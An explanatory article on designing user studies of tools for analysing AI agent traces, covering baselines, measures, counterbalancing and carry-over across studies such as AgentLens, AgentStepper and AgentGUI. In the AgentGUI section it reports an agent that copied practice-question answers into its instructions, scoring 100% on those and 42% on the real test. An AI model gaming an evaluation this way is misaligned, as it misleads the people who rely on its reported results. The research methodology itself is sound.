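# User studies of tools for analysing AI agent behaviour: task accuracy, completion time, SUS and Likert questionnaires

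## What these user studies compare and measure

In user studies of agent analysis tools, participants use a tool to read records of AI agents' behaviour. Researchers measure how much the participants understand, how long they take and what they think of the tool. The tool's developers usually run the study themselves because they want evidence that it improves on what people used before. Samples are small, often 8 to 20 people.

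### Agents, traces and analysis tools

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The agents in these studies run on a large language model, a program trained to continue text. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) divides a software development agent into three components: the language model, the tools available to it, such as a code search or a test runner, and an ordinary program that connects the two. The program sends the model a prompt, the model outputs a proposed action, and the program runs the matching tool. The tool's output then goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats.

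A developer can save everything that passes through this cycle. The record of one run is called a trace, transcript or trajectory. The AI company Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, the state of the environment after the run. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its trace by claiming that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

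Here is a short invented trace. A user wants to know a town's average monthly rainfall last year.

1. The agent receives the question and the name of a data file.
2. It writes a plan: open the file, add up the monthly figures, divide by the number of months.
3. It calls a tool that opens the file. The tool returns eleven figures, because the row for August is missing.
4. It writes a note that the file covers the whole year.
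5. It calls a tool that runs a script. The script adds the figures, gets 660 mm, and divides by 12.
6. It answers that the average was 55 mm a month.

The average over the eleven recorded months is 60 mm. Every tool call in the trace worked, and no error message appeared. A reader still finds the mistake quickly because the whole record fits on half a page.

Real traces can be very long. Hutter and Pradel cite an earlier analysis of software agents in which runs averaged between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent (a token is a word or part of one). A typical run had several dozen cycles. Even much shorter traces take time to read. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave participants two failed runs of 71 and 90 messages, or roughly 6,400 and 7,200 words. Participants had 15 minutes per run and read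 for about ten minutes before trying to change anything.

Agent logs are hard to analyse for reasons besides their length. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight people who build systems of several cooperating agents. Some of them needed to connect events far apart in the log, since a later action can correct an earlier failure. Some also had to work out things the log did not contain, such as whether the agents had followed their own plan. *AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with Reverie, a simulated community of 25 agents. Users could watch a replay of the simulation, but they had to wind it back and forth to find out why an agent had done something.

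An analysis tool is software that helps with this reading. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of automated methods, divides the work into three stages: capturing the record, structuring it, and analysing the result. The tools tested in user studies add an interface for a human reader. AgentLens draws each simulated agent's movements as a coloured curve and links an action to its possible causes. DiLLS summarises a run at three levels of detail. AgentStepper works like a debugger for ordinary programs, letting a developer pause the agent and edit a prompt before it is sent.

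### The parts of a comparative study

A comparative study needs participants, two conditions, some traces, a set of tasks and one or more measures. A condition is the system a participant uses for a set of tasks, either the new tool or an older system called the baseline. For example, in *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, their tool for displaying the work of coding agents, with 20 people who had experience of such agents. The two conditions were VibeTrace's display and the native log of OpenCode, the underlying coding agent. The traces were ten excerpts from real coding sessions, each with one multiple-choice question about what had happened, where an error lay or what had caused it. An online questionnaire recorded answers and response times.

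A good score with the new tool means little without a baseline. Someone who answers nine out of ten questions correctly with VibeTrace might have done as well with the plain log. The difference between the conditions is evidence for the tool only if the traces and questions were about equally hard in both.

The tasks also need a ground truth, the answer against which the researchers mark each response, and questions worded so that only that answer is defensible. Suppose the question about the rainfall trace is "At which step did the error enter?" The intended answer is step 4, where the agent mistook eleven months of data for a full year. But a participant could defend step 3, where the incomplete data arrived, or step 5, where the script divided by the wrong number. Unless the question rules out those readings, the researchers will mark down people who understood the trace.

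### Four measures, four questions

**Accuracy** is about whether people got it right. It is usually the share of questions on which a participant's response matches the ground truth.

**Completion time** measures how long participants take to reach an answer. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) argue that this matters because people delegate work to agents to save time, and hours spent reading traces use up part of that saving. Completion time is hard to interpret without accuracy, because participants can finish quickly by guessing.

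The **System Usability Scale** (SUS) measures how usable people find a system. Participants rate their agreement with ten statements, and a formula turns the ratings into one score from 0 to 100. The score doesn't measure how well participants understood the traces, so someone who misread every trace could still give the tool an excellent score.

**Other ratings** cover particular features or the effort involved. For features, researchers typically write their own Likert items, which are single statements rated on a scale from disagree to agree. For effort, many use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has separate ratings for mental demand, frustration and other aspects of workload. Studies can also examine trust separately. *ReTrace* (2025), which covers a tool for language models' reasoning text rather than for agents, has separate research questions on comprehension, on workload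 and time, and on trust.

Different measures can give different impressions of a tool within one study. In Hutter and Pradel's experiment, people scored about the same on questions about a trace with AgentStepper (67%) as with conventional tools (64%), but their mean frustration was 2.4 out of 7 with AgentStepper and 5.4 without it. On a separate task, finding bugs in the program that runs the agent, the success rates were 60% with AgentStepper and 17% without it. How much AgentStepper appears to help therefore depends on the measure and the task, and the experiment had only twelve participants.

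### The AgentLens study

The AgentLens study is a good running example because it used all four measures in one session. Lu and colleagues recruited 14 people from a local university, mostly undergraduate or graduate students, in fields that included computer science, software engineering and sociology. Some had a developer's expertise in systems of language-model agents, while others had only used one. None had helped design AgentLens. Eight other people had done that earlier, and their knowledge of the tool would have made them poor judges of it.

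Every participant used two systems, and both drew on logs from the Reverie simulation. One was AgentLens. The other was a baseline that combined a map replay with text descriptions and full event lists. A session had three stages:

- **Introduction, 10 minutes.** The researchers explained the project, collected personal details and obtained permission to record. They also described each view of both systems and demonstrated them on an example.
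- **Tasks, 40 minutes.** Participants worked on questions about the simulated agents with each system, in random order, while the researchers recorded accuracy and time. Each system had its own version of every task, meant to be equally difficult, so that nobody could repeat a remembered answer.
- **Interview, 30 minutes.** Participants rated eight statements about AgentLens from 1 to 5, such as "The event summary is informative." They also filled in the SUS questionnaire, and the researchers encouraged them to explain their ratings aloud.

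The introduction had a lot to cover in ten minutes, so participants who were new to this kind of simulation may still have been learning the interfaces when they started the first timed tasks.

Both questionnaires in the interview covered only AgentLens, so Lu and colleagues had no baseline ratings to compare with its mean SUS score of 67.5 or with participants' ratings of how well its views helped with the analysis. The accuracy and time results, which mostly favoured AgentLens, do come from a comparison with the baseline. The same people took part in both the comparison and the interview, within the same 80 minutes.

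AgentLens was an early case, and its developers believed it was the first visual analysis system for agent behaviour in this type of simulation. Several comparative studies followed in 2026, mostly on agents that write code or do research tasks.

| Study | Tool | People | Systems per person | What the researchers recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lu and colleagues | AgentLens | 14 | Two | Accuracy and time; SUS and feature ratings for AgentLens only |
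| Hutter and Pradel | AgentStepper | 12 | One | Trace comprehension, bugs found, workload |
| Sheng and colleagues | DiLLS | 12 | Two | Errors found, ratings, workload |
| Zhao and colleagues | AgentGUI | 8 | Two | Accuracy, time, workload |
| Yan and colleagues | VibeTrace | 20 | Two | Accuracy, time |

### Studies with no second system

Other researchers give people only the new tool. These studies are useful for exploring what people do with the tool, where they get stuck and what they would change, but they cannot show that it is better than another tool.

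Epperson and colleagues' work on AGDebugger is mainly of this kind. AGDebugger lets a developer take a team of agents back to an earlier message, edit that message and run the team again from there. The paper reports 14 participants in two groups with different jobs.

Six of the participants compared two versions of AGDebugger. Each looked for errors in one failed run with the full version, and in a different failed run with a reduced version that had no message resets or overview chart. The researchers varied the order evenly across participants. The researchers judged the error descriptions from the two versions equally good, and reported no accuracy scores or completion times for either. Five of the six participants preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit messages, but this very small comparison did not show that the full version helped them find errors.

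The other eight people used only the full version. Each received one failed run, a list of the errors that the earlier group had found, and 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer while thinking aloud. In one run, the agents had been asked how many at-bats the Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. Participants made 24 edits across the eight sessions. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the web-browsing agent to sort the table by walks and read off the first row. Five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan.

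A baseline would have added little to this list of strategies, because the reduced version did not allow editing. The lack of a baseline matters more for the success rate. Two of the eight participants got the agents to the correct answer, both by editing messages near the start of the run. It is unclear whether AGDebugger helped, since some people might have done as well by rewriting the prompt and starting over.

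*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026; a different Yan from the one behind VibeTrace) evaluated its tool without comparing it to another. The tool lines up repeated attempts by the same agents at the same task, so that a developer can compare the runs and see where they diverge. Five experts who had not helped to design it each spent about 70 minutes in a session, working through five guided tasks on a prepared case in which agents had tried to rebalance an investment portfolio. A typical task was to use the summary view to form a general picture of the outcomes. Tasks like this have no ground truth, and the paper reports no accuracy or time results. The evidence consists of NASA-TLX ratings and interviews.

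Mean mental demand was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, but the experts did not rate a plain log for comparison, so the score doesn't show whether InconLens is less demanding to use. One participant recalled spending hours comparing logs line by line before using InconLens, but that is a comparison from memory with other work. The abstract's claim that developers identify divergence points "more efficiently" therefore goes further than this study could test. The interviews support a narrower claim, that people who build such systems could follow the intended workflow and found the shared milestones useful as checkpoints. Participants also asked for specific changes, such as collapsible panels.

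*TraceView* (2026) presents a tool for reading the traces of program-repair agents. Five computer science researchers tried the tool and completed a survey. The paper states that the goal was design feedback, not statistical validation.

VibeTrace reports both kinds of study. One is the comparison with 20 people. In the other, eight experts used the tool on two live coding tasks, then completed the SUS questionnaire and an interview. The multiple-choice questions in the comparison were about finished traces, so they could not cover one of VibeTrace's main functions, letting a user step in and redirect an agent during a run. The expert sessions covered this function but had no baseline.

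## Choosing a fair baseline

When a study does include a second system, the meaning of a good result depends on that system. Suppose a viewer shows each step of the rainfall trace as a card and puts a warning on any tool result with a missing row. People would probably find the mistake faster in this viewer than in a plain text file, but the comparison can't show whether this is because of the cards, the warning, or a text file that was awkward to search. It may still be the comparison that matters to a developer who reads text files all day.

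### Three kinds of baseline

One possible baseline is current practice, which is what the intended users would use without the new tool. For agent traces, this is often the raw log in a text editor. If participants do better with the new tool, that supports the claim that people who work this way would benefit from switching. The comparison doesn't show which part of the tool helped, and the claim becomes outdated when people change how they work.

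A rival viewer is another finished program for reading traces. If the new tool beats one, this supports the claim that it is better than that particular program for the tasks tested. The result matters more when the rival is a good one.

An ablated version is the new tool with one component removed, for example a card viewer without its warnings. If people do worse without the component, the component helps. This comparison can't show whether the whole tool is better than anything people already use.

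AgentStepper's baseline is the clearest example of current practice. The control group received the agents' console output and detailed log files and could open them in any file viewer; all six people chose VSCode, a widely used code editor. Hutter and Pradel think reading raw logs is probably the most common way to debug an agent. They also mention log viewers from OpenAI and LangChain that offer search and filtering, but did not test AgentStepper against them.

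VibeTrace's baseline, OpenCode's native log, is also current practice, at least for OpenCode users. However, participants saw both formats inside an online questionnaire, and Yan and colleagues do not specify whether they could click and expand steps or only look at a static picture. If the pictures were static, the faster and more accurate answers with VibeTrace are good evidence that its layout is better than the log's, whereas if the views were interactive, they are good evidence that the working program is better.

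Lu and colleagues built the baseline for AgentLens themselves, imitating the replays that simulation projects usually provide. Alongside the map replay, participants could read each agent's current location, action and dialogue, and its full record of memories and events. When researchers build the system they hope to beat, readers have to trust that it is no worse than the existing tools it imitates. This baseline was probably no worse than Reverie, because it put the replay and the records in one program, while Reverie's users had to watch the recording and check the raw log separately.

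Zhao and colleagues compared AgentGUI with Hermes Dashboard. The dashboard is the native viewer for Hermes, the open-source agent whose runs the participants read. It already organises the trace, so it is a harder baseline to beat than a raw log.

The DiLLS baseline is an ablation that removes several features at once. To imitate how developers read logs in platforms such as AutoGen Studio, Sheng and colleagues replaced the two main views of their interface with a chronological log. They kept the rest of the interface the same, including the panel with the user's query and the answer. The replaced views contained the summaries, the success and failure marks, the filters and the links between levels of detail, so the better results with DiLLS can only be attributed to these features together.

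The reduced version of AGDebugger had a similar role. Epperson and colleagues say it represents a workflow in which developers can read logs but not explore them interactively. Using a stripped-down version of the new tool to represent current practice is convenient, but it can make current practice look worse than it is, since developers at work have editor search, scripts and several windows.

| Study | Baseline | Kind | Main additions in the new tool |
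| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hutter and Pradel | Console output and log files in VSCode | Current practice | One-sentence summaries, code changes over time |
| Yan and colleagues (VibeTrace) | OpenCode's terminal output | Current practice | Structured drawing of the trace |
| Lu and colleagues | Map replay, text panel, full event records | Current practice, rebuilt by the researchers | Summaries, topic search, cause tracing |
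| Zhao and colleagues | Hermes Dashboard | Rival viewer | Time chart, separate tabs and cards for different kinds of event |
| Sheng and colleagues | DiLLS with a chronological log instead of two views | Ablation of several components | Summaries, status marks, filters, linked levels |

### Parity of information, search and training

A realistic baseline can still make participants perform worse for reasons unrelated to the idea being tested. It helps to check separately whether the two conditions offer the same information, equally good search and equal preparation.

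Two conditions have parity of information if a participant could find or work out the answer to every question in either of them. Zhao and colleagues took care over this, listing five categories of information (messages, tool calls, time breakdown, files and terminal output) and where each one appears in both interfaces. The time breakdown is the least equal. AgentGUI charts how long the agent spent on each activity, while the dashboard only timestamps each message, so dashboard users have to subtract each timestamp from the next to find the longest step. The chart's advantage is one of the things the study set out to measure, but only two or three of the 14 or 15 questions on each trace were about time. With more of them, AgentGUI's average lead could easily have been larger, without any change to either interface.

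The AgentStepper study did not provide the same information in both conditions on at least one task. Participants had to find out why RepairAgent, an agent that fixes bugs, had failed. It failed because its edits never reached the code, although the tool call had returned a success message. AgentStepper saves the state of the code as the agent works and displays the differences, so its users could see that nothing had changed. Hutter and Pradel acknowledge that this information is very hard to get from the logs alone.

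Collecting the code changes is part of what AgentStepper contributes, so it made sense to show them to participants. More people found the bug with AgentStepper, but this may be because they had better evidence rather than because the tool arranges the trace as a conversation. Giving the control group a plain list of the code changes alongside the logs would have tested this.

Parity of search means that people can find a known word, agent or step with about the same effort in both conditions. One AgentLens task asked how news of a topic, such as a Valentine's Day party, had spread through the simulated town. Most people using AgentLens went straight to a search function that highlights where a topic occurs in the agents' memories. Nearly everyone using the baseline thought the task was impossible. The AgentLens paper describes no comparable search in the baseline, so the task largely compared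 having a search box with not having one. Keyword search would be easy to add to the baseline, and any remaining difference would be much better evidence that AgentLens's drawing of the agents' movements helps.

The control group in the AgentStepper study was well equipped because it used VSCode, which can search every log file at once. The other group was instructed to use only AgentStepper's own features.

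Parity of training means that participants know each system equally well when the timed tasks begin. Equal training time does not guarantee this. In Hutter and Pradel's study, the experimenter read from a script and gave each group three minutes of explanation and three minutes to practise. The control group then worked in an editor of their own choice, which they had probably used many times before, while the other group had only six minutes of training on AgentStepper. This imbalance puts the new tool at a disadvantage, so a result in its favour is more convincing.

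The DiLLS procedure somewhat favours the tool. Before the DiLLS condition, participants had a five-minute tutorial and 15 minutes to get used to the tool. The paper describes no such preparation for the baseline. A chronological log needs less explanation than several linked views, but the task itself lasted only 20 minutes, and people may have used the practice period to learn about agents as well as how to use the tool. One participant had never realised that agents could skip planned tasks until DiLLS made it visible. Someone who learns this during practice has an advantage in the DiLLS condition, but has it in the baseline condition only if DiLLS came first. A practice case with the plain log would have made the comparison fairer.

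Zhao and colleagues went furthest in reducing the effect of unfamiliarity. They gave each participant five minutes to explore (the paper does not specify whether this was per interface) and included directions to the relevant information in the quiz. This removed most of the work of navigating, so the shorter times with AgentGUI are evidence about how quickly people can read an answer once they know where to look. The design is sensible for a study of how to display traces, but it would be wrong for testing whether newcomers can pick up the tool unaided, because a developer who has just installed AgentGUI gets no such directions.

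### When the new tool includes a language model

Several of these tools include text that a language model wrote about the trace. AgentStepper uses a model to condense each event into one sentence, and also gives the model the preceding event so that the summary can focus on what changed. A language model also writes the summaries in AgentLens and DiLLS.

A raw log is a poor baseline for testing whether the visual design of such a tool works. Suppose participants have to explain what went wrong in the rainfall trace, and the card for step 4 has the summary "treats eleven months of data as a full year". They can copy the answer from the card, but the same sentence in a text file would have helped them just as much. A worse summary, such as "confirms that the data are complete", would lead people to miss the error in either format.

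The DiLLS study has a milder version of this problem. The tool's top-level summary labels each planned action as completed, failed or not started, and nine of the 12 participants used these labels to decide where to look, so part of the diagnosis was done before they began. Showing the same labels in a plain column beside the chronological log might have provided much of the benefit, but the study did not test this.

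Current practice also includes pasting a long log into a chatbot, or pointing a coding assistant at the folder and asking what went wrong. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a system that writes diagnostic reports about large collections of traces. Its user study assumed that participants would work with a coding assistant. To qualify, they had to use Claude Code or Cursor to count the tool calls in each trace of a sample. In the main task, they received a report and 250 traces and tried to improve the program that ran the agent.

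That study compared reports written by different systems, so it did not test a specialised tool against an assistant alone. Participants did not know which system had written their report, and this blinding is worth copying. Blinding is difficult when people compare two interfaces, because the new one is usually obvious, but easy when they compare two pieces of text.

*XAgen* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tests a tool for people who build multi-agent workflows, including people with little technical background. The tool turns the log into a flowchart, lets users comment on outputs and edit the agents' instructions, and uses a language model to judge whether each output met its goal. Eight people from the researchers' organisation used both XAgen and a baseline, with the order of systems and tasks counterbalanced. They had to improve two deliberately flawed workflows, one for designing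 a web page and one for writing a related-work section with a summary table.

The baseline for XAgen combined raw logs with AgentOps, a commercial monitoring dashboard, so it mixed current practice with a rival viewer. It had no chatbot. A model judged each output for XAgen users but not for baseline users, and this may have mattered a good deal. Some participants pasted the judge's explanations into their new instructions for the agents, and one found its feedback sometimes more thorough than their own. Participants still liked the flowchart best of the three features. The study collected only ratings and comments, so it can't show how much the judge or the flowchart improved anyone's work.

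Wang and colleagues plan to address this by removing each feature in turn and measuring time and accuracy. That would separate the effect of the flowchart from that of the judge, but it needs four versions of the tool (the full one and three reduced ones). It still would not include the chatbot a user might use instead.

### Adding a chatbot condition

None of the five studies in the table gave people a raw log and a chatbot, and neither did the XAgen study. A study of a tool with built-in summaries should add this as a third condition, alongside the raw log alone and the new tool. Participants would get the same log files as the control group and could ask a language model anything about them. The chatbot should use the same model that writes the tool's summaries, because otherwise a difference in results could come from the model rather than the interface. If people do better with the tool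 than with the raw log alone, but no better than with the chatbot, a developer who already has a chatbot has little reason to install the tool.

A different third condition would put the tool's own summaries in a plain text file beside the log. This isolates the effect of the visual design better than a chatbot does, because the wording is the same in both conditions. People with a chatbot ask their own questions and get different answers. But most papers on these tools claim that developers will work better with them, and a chatbot is the more relevant baseline for that claim.

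For the chatbot condition, researchers should fix the model version and save every prompt. They should also let participants paste in the study's questions, because real users would do the same. Participants may then pass on the model's answers without reading the trace. Researchers can check how well the model does alone by giving it every question beforehand. If it gets 14 out of 15 right, high accuracy in the chatbot condition would mostly reflect the model's ability. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, TRAIL, on which leading models located only a small fraction of the errors in agent traces. Models have improved a lot since then, so researchers would have to run the check with a current one.

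Running the model alone requires no participants, but adding the third condition means recruiting more people or asking more of each one. In a between-subjects study like AgentStepper's, with six people per group, the total rises from 12 to 18. In a within-subjects study the same people can use all three systems, but each session is longer and includes another trace. Fully balancing the traces also takes more people. Sheng and colleagues had four cases and two conditions, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 ways to assign a different case to each condition, one for each participant. With three conditions there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, so complete balancing would need 24 people. Twelve would be enough for each case to appear equally often in each condition, but half of the combinations would be missing.

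These numbers only keep the design balanced. The tool will probably differ less from a chatbot than from a raw log, and detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Researchers who can't recruit more participants could drop the raw log and compare the tool with the chatbot alone. They could no longer compare their results directly with earlier studies, but they would learn more about whether the tool is worth using now.

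## Who uses which system, in what order, on which traces

In a between-subjects design, each participant uses either the tool being tested or the baseline, and the researchers compare the two groups. In a within-subjects design, every participant uses both, and the researchers compare each person's two results. Among the studies in the earlier tables, only AgentStepper's was between-subjects.

### One system per person, or both

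People differ a lot in how quickly they read traces. Suppose one participant needs 60 seconds per question with a plain log and another needs 180. In a between-subjects study with six people per group, one more slow reader in either group could hide a useful tool's benefit or make a useless tool look good. A within-subjects study reduces this problem by subtracting each person's time with the tool from their time with the baseline. A slow reader is slow in both conditions, so most of the slowness cancels out.

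The size of this benefit depends on r, the correlation between a person's two results. If times in both conditions have the same variance σ², the variance of the average difference is 2σ²(1 − r)/n in a within-subjects study of n people and 2σ²/n in a between-subjects study with n people in each group. To match the precision of a within-subjects study of n people, a between-subjects study needs 2n/(1 − r) people in total. With r = 0.5, eight people who use both systems give the same precision as 32 who use one each. With r = 0, they give the same precision as only 16, because the only remaining benefit is that each person supplies two results.

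Knowing the correlation r would help when planning a study, but Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues note in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments* that few software engineering researchers have reported it. A study of an agent tool could report it in one line.

*The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) describes between-subjects designs as the traditional approach in experimental economics. In software engineering, by contrast, *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Vegas, Apa and Juristo) found that 68 of 124 experiments with human participants in papers from 2012 to 2014 used a crossover design. This is a within-subjects design in which different people use the systems in different orders.

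The choice of design also depends on whom the result is meant to describe. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, argues that a between-subjects design is necessary when researchers want to know how a treatment works on people without practice, since anyone in a second condition has already had some. Replying to E. C. Poulton's general warning against within-subjects designs, Greenwald accepted that one condition can alter the effect of another, but denied that between-subjects results are always the standard for validity. Validity depends on how closely the study resembles the setting in which people will apply its results. A developer who adopts a new trace viewer has usually read plenty of logs before, so a participant who has just read one may be realistic.

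### How the first system can affect the second

**Practice** makes people better at a task through repetition. After answering ten questions about one trace, a participant knows what a tool call looks like and what kinds of questions to expect. **Fatigue** makes people worse, and a long session can produce both effects. Both depend on how late in the session a task comes, not on which system the participant used before it.

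Memory of answers depends on the trace. A participant who has already found the mistake in the rainfall trace doesn't have to look for it again, whichever system displays it the second time.

**Carry-over** occurs when using one system changes how a person performs with the next, so it depends on which system came first. For example, the lesson about skipped tasks that one participant learned from DiLLS could carry over to the plain log.

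Mood can also cause carry-over. Vegas and colleagues discuss an experiment on two programming languages in which participants knew Java but not Scala. Those who began with Scala might get stuck and start the Java task feeling bad about the whole experiment. Similarly, someone who has spent 20 minutes struggling with a raw log could be less willing to learn a new viewer, or so relieved to have it that they try harder.

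Greenwald also describes sensitisation, in which participants notice the difference between two conditions and respond to what they think the researcher expects. A person who sees both a polished viewer and a plain log can usually guess which one the researchers built. He suggests disguising the difference, but this is hard to do with two interfaces. A between-subjects study makes the comparison less obvious, although participants may still realise they are testing someone's new tool.

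### What a random order can fix

Lu and colleagues say they randomised the order of systems in the AgentLens study to stop participants repeating answers from memory. Random order doesn't prevent that, although it does help control for practice effects.

Suppose a question takes 100 seconds with the baseline and 70 with the tool, a true saving of 30 seconds, and practice makes people 20 seconds faster with whichever system they use second. People who start with the tool take 70 seconds with it and 80 with the baseline, so the tool appears to save 10 seconds. People who start with the baseline take 100 seconds with it and 50 with the tool, so the tool appears to save 50. If half the participants follow each order, the average apparent saving equals the true 30 seconds.

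If 10 of 14 participants happen to use the tool second, the average becomes (10 × 50 + 4 × 10)/14 = 38.6 seconds. If 10 use the same tool first instead, the average is 21.4 seconds.

Uneven splits are common when researchers toss a coin to decide which system each participant uses first. With 14 participants, the split is 7–7 only 21% of the time, and 10–4 or more uneven, in either direction, 18% of the time. Lu and colleagues do not report how many of their 14 participants began with each system.

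Block randomisation is an easy way to keep the two orders balanced. In this method, described in Texas State University's textbook *Experimental Research*, every condition occurs once, in random order, before any occurs again. With two orders, one person in each new pair of participants starts with the tool and the other starts with the baseline. The two groups therefore never differ by more than one person, even if recruitment stops early.

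The researchers can also correct for an uneven split afterwards by calculating the average saving separately for each order and then averaging the two results. With 10 people in one group and four in the other, this still gives (50 + 10)/2 = 30 seconds. The estimate is somewhat less precise than with a 7–7 split because half of it comes from only four people.

Neither remedy works when participants remember their answers. Suppose participants see the same questions about the same trace twice, and answer from memory in 5 seconds the second time. The tool-first group takes 70 seconds with the tool and 5 with the baseline. The baseline-first group takes 100 seconds with the baseline and 5 with the tool. The apparent savings from the tool are −65 and 95 seconds, which average 15. This is half the true saving of 30 seconds, even though the order is balanced, because the second set of times contains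 no information about either system.

Random order spreads the advantage of going second across both systems but doesn't remove it. Only new questions or new traces prevent participants from reusing an answer. New questions on the same trace remove only part of the advantage, because participants who have read the trace already know what happened in it.

### Different traces for each system

The AgentLens study used a separate version of every task for each system, which kept participants from reusing remembered answers. But the paper contains no evidence that the versions were equally difficult. If the baseline's version of a question takes 20 seconds longer to answer whichever system is used, the times in the example become 120 and 70 seconds, and the saving appears to be 50 seconds instead of 30. Changing the order of the systems does not affect this error.

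Small differences between the versions of a question matter more when the measured effect is small. On one question about interactions between agents, participants were 78% faster with AgentLens, and a slightly easier version probably doesn't explain much of that. On the simplest question, the average time fell by about four seconds, from 12 to 8, which a difference in wording could explain.

Researchers can check that two versions are equally difficult by running a pilot study in which other people answer both versions with the same system. But a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. If the estimated difference in completion time is uncertain by 30 seconds either way, the pilot can't rule out a difference of 20 seconds. Researchers can also match the versions on features that probably affect difficulty, such as the length of the trace and the distance between an action and its cause.

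A better solution is to stop relying on equality. If half the participants read a trace with the tool and half read it with the baseline, a hard trace slows both conditions by the same average amount. Crossing two orders with two sets of traces gives four sequences:

| Sequence | First system and traces | Second system and traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | New tool, set X | Baseline, set Y |
| 2 | Baseline, set X | New tool, set Y |
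| 3 | New tool, set Y | Baseline, set X |
| 4 | Baseline, set Y | New tool, set X |

The number of participants should be a multiple of four, so that each sequence in the table gets the same number of people. With 12 participants, three follow each sequence. Six people then read set X with the tool, three in the first half of the session and three in the second, and the same is true of every other pairing of set and system. The AgentLens study had 14 participants and would have needed 12 or 16 to fill this table evenly.

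If a study uses only sequences 1 and 4, the order of the systems is balanced, but everyone reads set X with the tool, so the tool will look better than it is if set X is easier. Using only sequences 1 and 2 is much safer because each set appears equally often with each system. However, set X always comes first, so the researchers can't tell whether people got faster through practice or because set Y was easier.

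Vegas and colleagues accepted this second limitation in their own software testing experiment. All their students worked on one program in the first week and another in the second. If both programs had been used in the same week, students could have told each other about the faults. Participants in a study of agent tools could also share what they find if the study recruits from one laboratory and runs for several days.

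The traces in the two sets can still differ in ways that affect the results. A trace in one set might contain an error message that is easy to find by searching the log, while a trace in the other is easier to understand from a diagram. Researchers should therefore report results for each trace as well as the average. The DiLLS study varied its material more than the table above does, assigning cases differently for each participant.

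### The AgentGUI study

In the AgentGUI study, Zhao and colleagues had an agent carry out two research tasks. These were to train a program that classifies medical images and to improve the instructions that a language model receives before answering medical exam questions. The agent did each task twice, which gave four traces, so that the results would not depend on one unusual run.

The runs were quite different. One image-training run lasted 23 minutes, and the agent had to recover after the disk filled up. The other lasted 20 minutes and included three failed attempts at training. In one of the instruction-writing runs, which lasted 19 minutes, the agent broke the rules by copying answers to the practice questions into the instructions. It scored 100% on those questions but only 42% on the real test. In the other, which lasted 40 minutes, the agent also began to copy answers but then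 rewrote the instructions without them.

Eight participants each read one run from each of two tasks, using AgentGUI for one and the Hermes Dashboard for the other. Four started with AgentGUI. Nobody saw the same task twice, so nobody could reuse an answer. Two people read each run with each tool, so a long run, such as the 40-minute one, added the same number of readings to both tools' results.

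Two interface orders, two ways to pair the tasks with the interfaces, and two possible runs for each of the two tasks give 16 combinations. Eight people could not cover them all, so Zhao and colleagues used a balanced selection, which is a sensible compromise for a small study. Each person's result still includes the difference between the two tasks as well as the difference between the two interfaces. The balancing prevents the task difference from favouring AgentGUI on average, but that difference still makes individual results more variable.

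Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, a reduction of 38% (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031). They were faster with AgentGUI on all five types of question. The difference was statistically significant for questions about how the agent spent its time, which took 59 seconds less, and for questions about the files it produced, which took 74 seconds less.

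The p-values come from an exact sign-flip test, which uses each of the eight participants' average time with AgentGUI minus their average time with the dashboard. If the interface made no difference, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the signs, and p is the share of them that gives an average at least as far from zero as the observed average. The smallest possible p is 2/256, or 0.008, which normally requires all eight people to be faster with the same interface. The times for questions about the agent's use of time reached this minimum. For overall time, p was 6/256, or 0.023, so at least one person was slower with AgentGUI overall.

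The time result is fairly convincing for so small a study. The accuracy result is weaker because the gap between the interfaces depends quite heavily on one person, whose score of 50% with the dashboard lowered the average. The other seven scores average about 84%.

Zhao and colleagues also report how they cleaned the data. They removed one question for a participant who was interrupted while the timer ran to 833 seconds. With about 14 questions per trace, that time would have added roughly 50 seconds to the participant's average. They dropped another question for everyone because it had no correct answer, and on two more they accepted either of two defensible answers. One participant had a hardware problem during the first three questions; the main analysis includes those times, and a second analysis leaves them out. These decisions are reasonable, but researchers would do better to write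 the rules before seeing the results, since a few such choices can shift an average based on eight people.

The participants were unpaid volunteers, and none was an author of the paper. Zhao and colleagues describe them as a small and rather homogeneous group.

### When balancing the order is not enough

In the earlier example, people gained 20 seconds on whichever system they used second. Carry-over can make the gains unequal. Suppose people learn how agents fail by using the tool, so those who start with it become 40 seconds faster on the baseline, while those who start with the baseline become only 10 seconds faster on the tool.

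| Group | First system | Second system | Apparent saving from the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool first | Tool, 70 s | Baseline, 60 s | −10 s |
| Baseline first | Baseline, 100 s | Tool, 60 s | 40 s |

With equal numbers in each group, the average saving is 15 seconds, but the true saving for people new to both systems is 30. Psychologists call this asymmetric transfer, and it was central to Poulton's objection to within-subjects designs. Greenwald agreed that counterbalancing is only a partial remedy, because carry-over between two conditions may not be equal in both directions. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, likewise note that counterbalancing works if carry-over is symmetric, which researchers often can't verify in advance.

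The error in the average saving is half the difference between the two gains (tool minus log), which here is (10 − 40)/2 = −15 seconds. When people learn something useful from the tool, it therefore looks less helpful than it is. The tool can also look better than it is. Suppose people who have used the tool find the plain log so tedious that they become 10 seconds slower on it, while people who start with the log gain 10 seconds on the tool. The average saving is then 40 seconds, which is 10 seconds too high.

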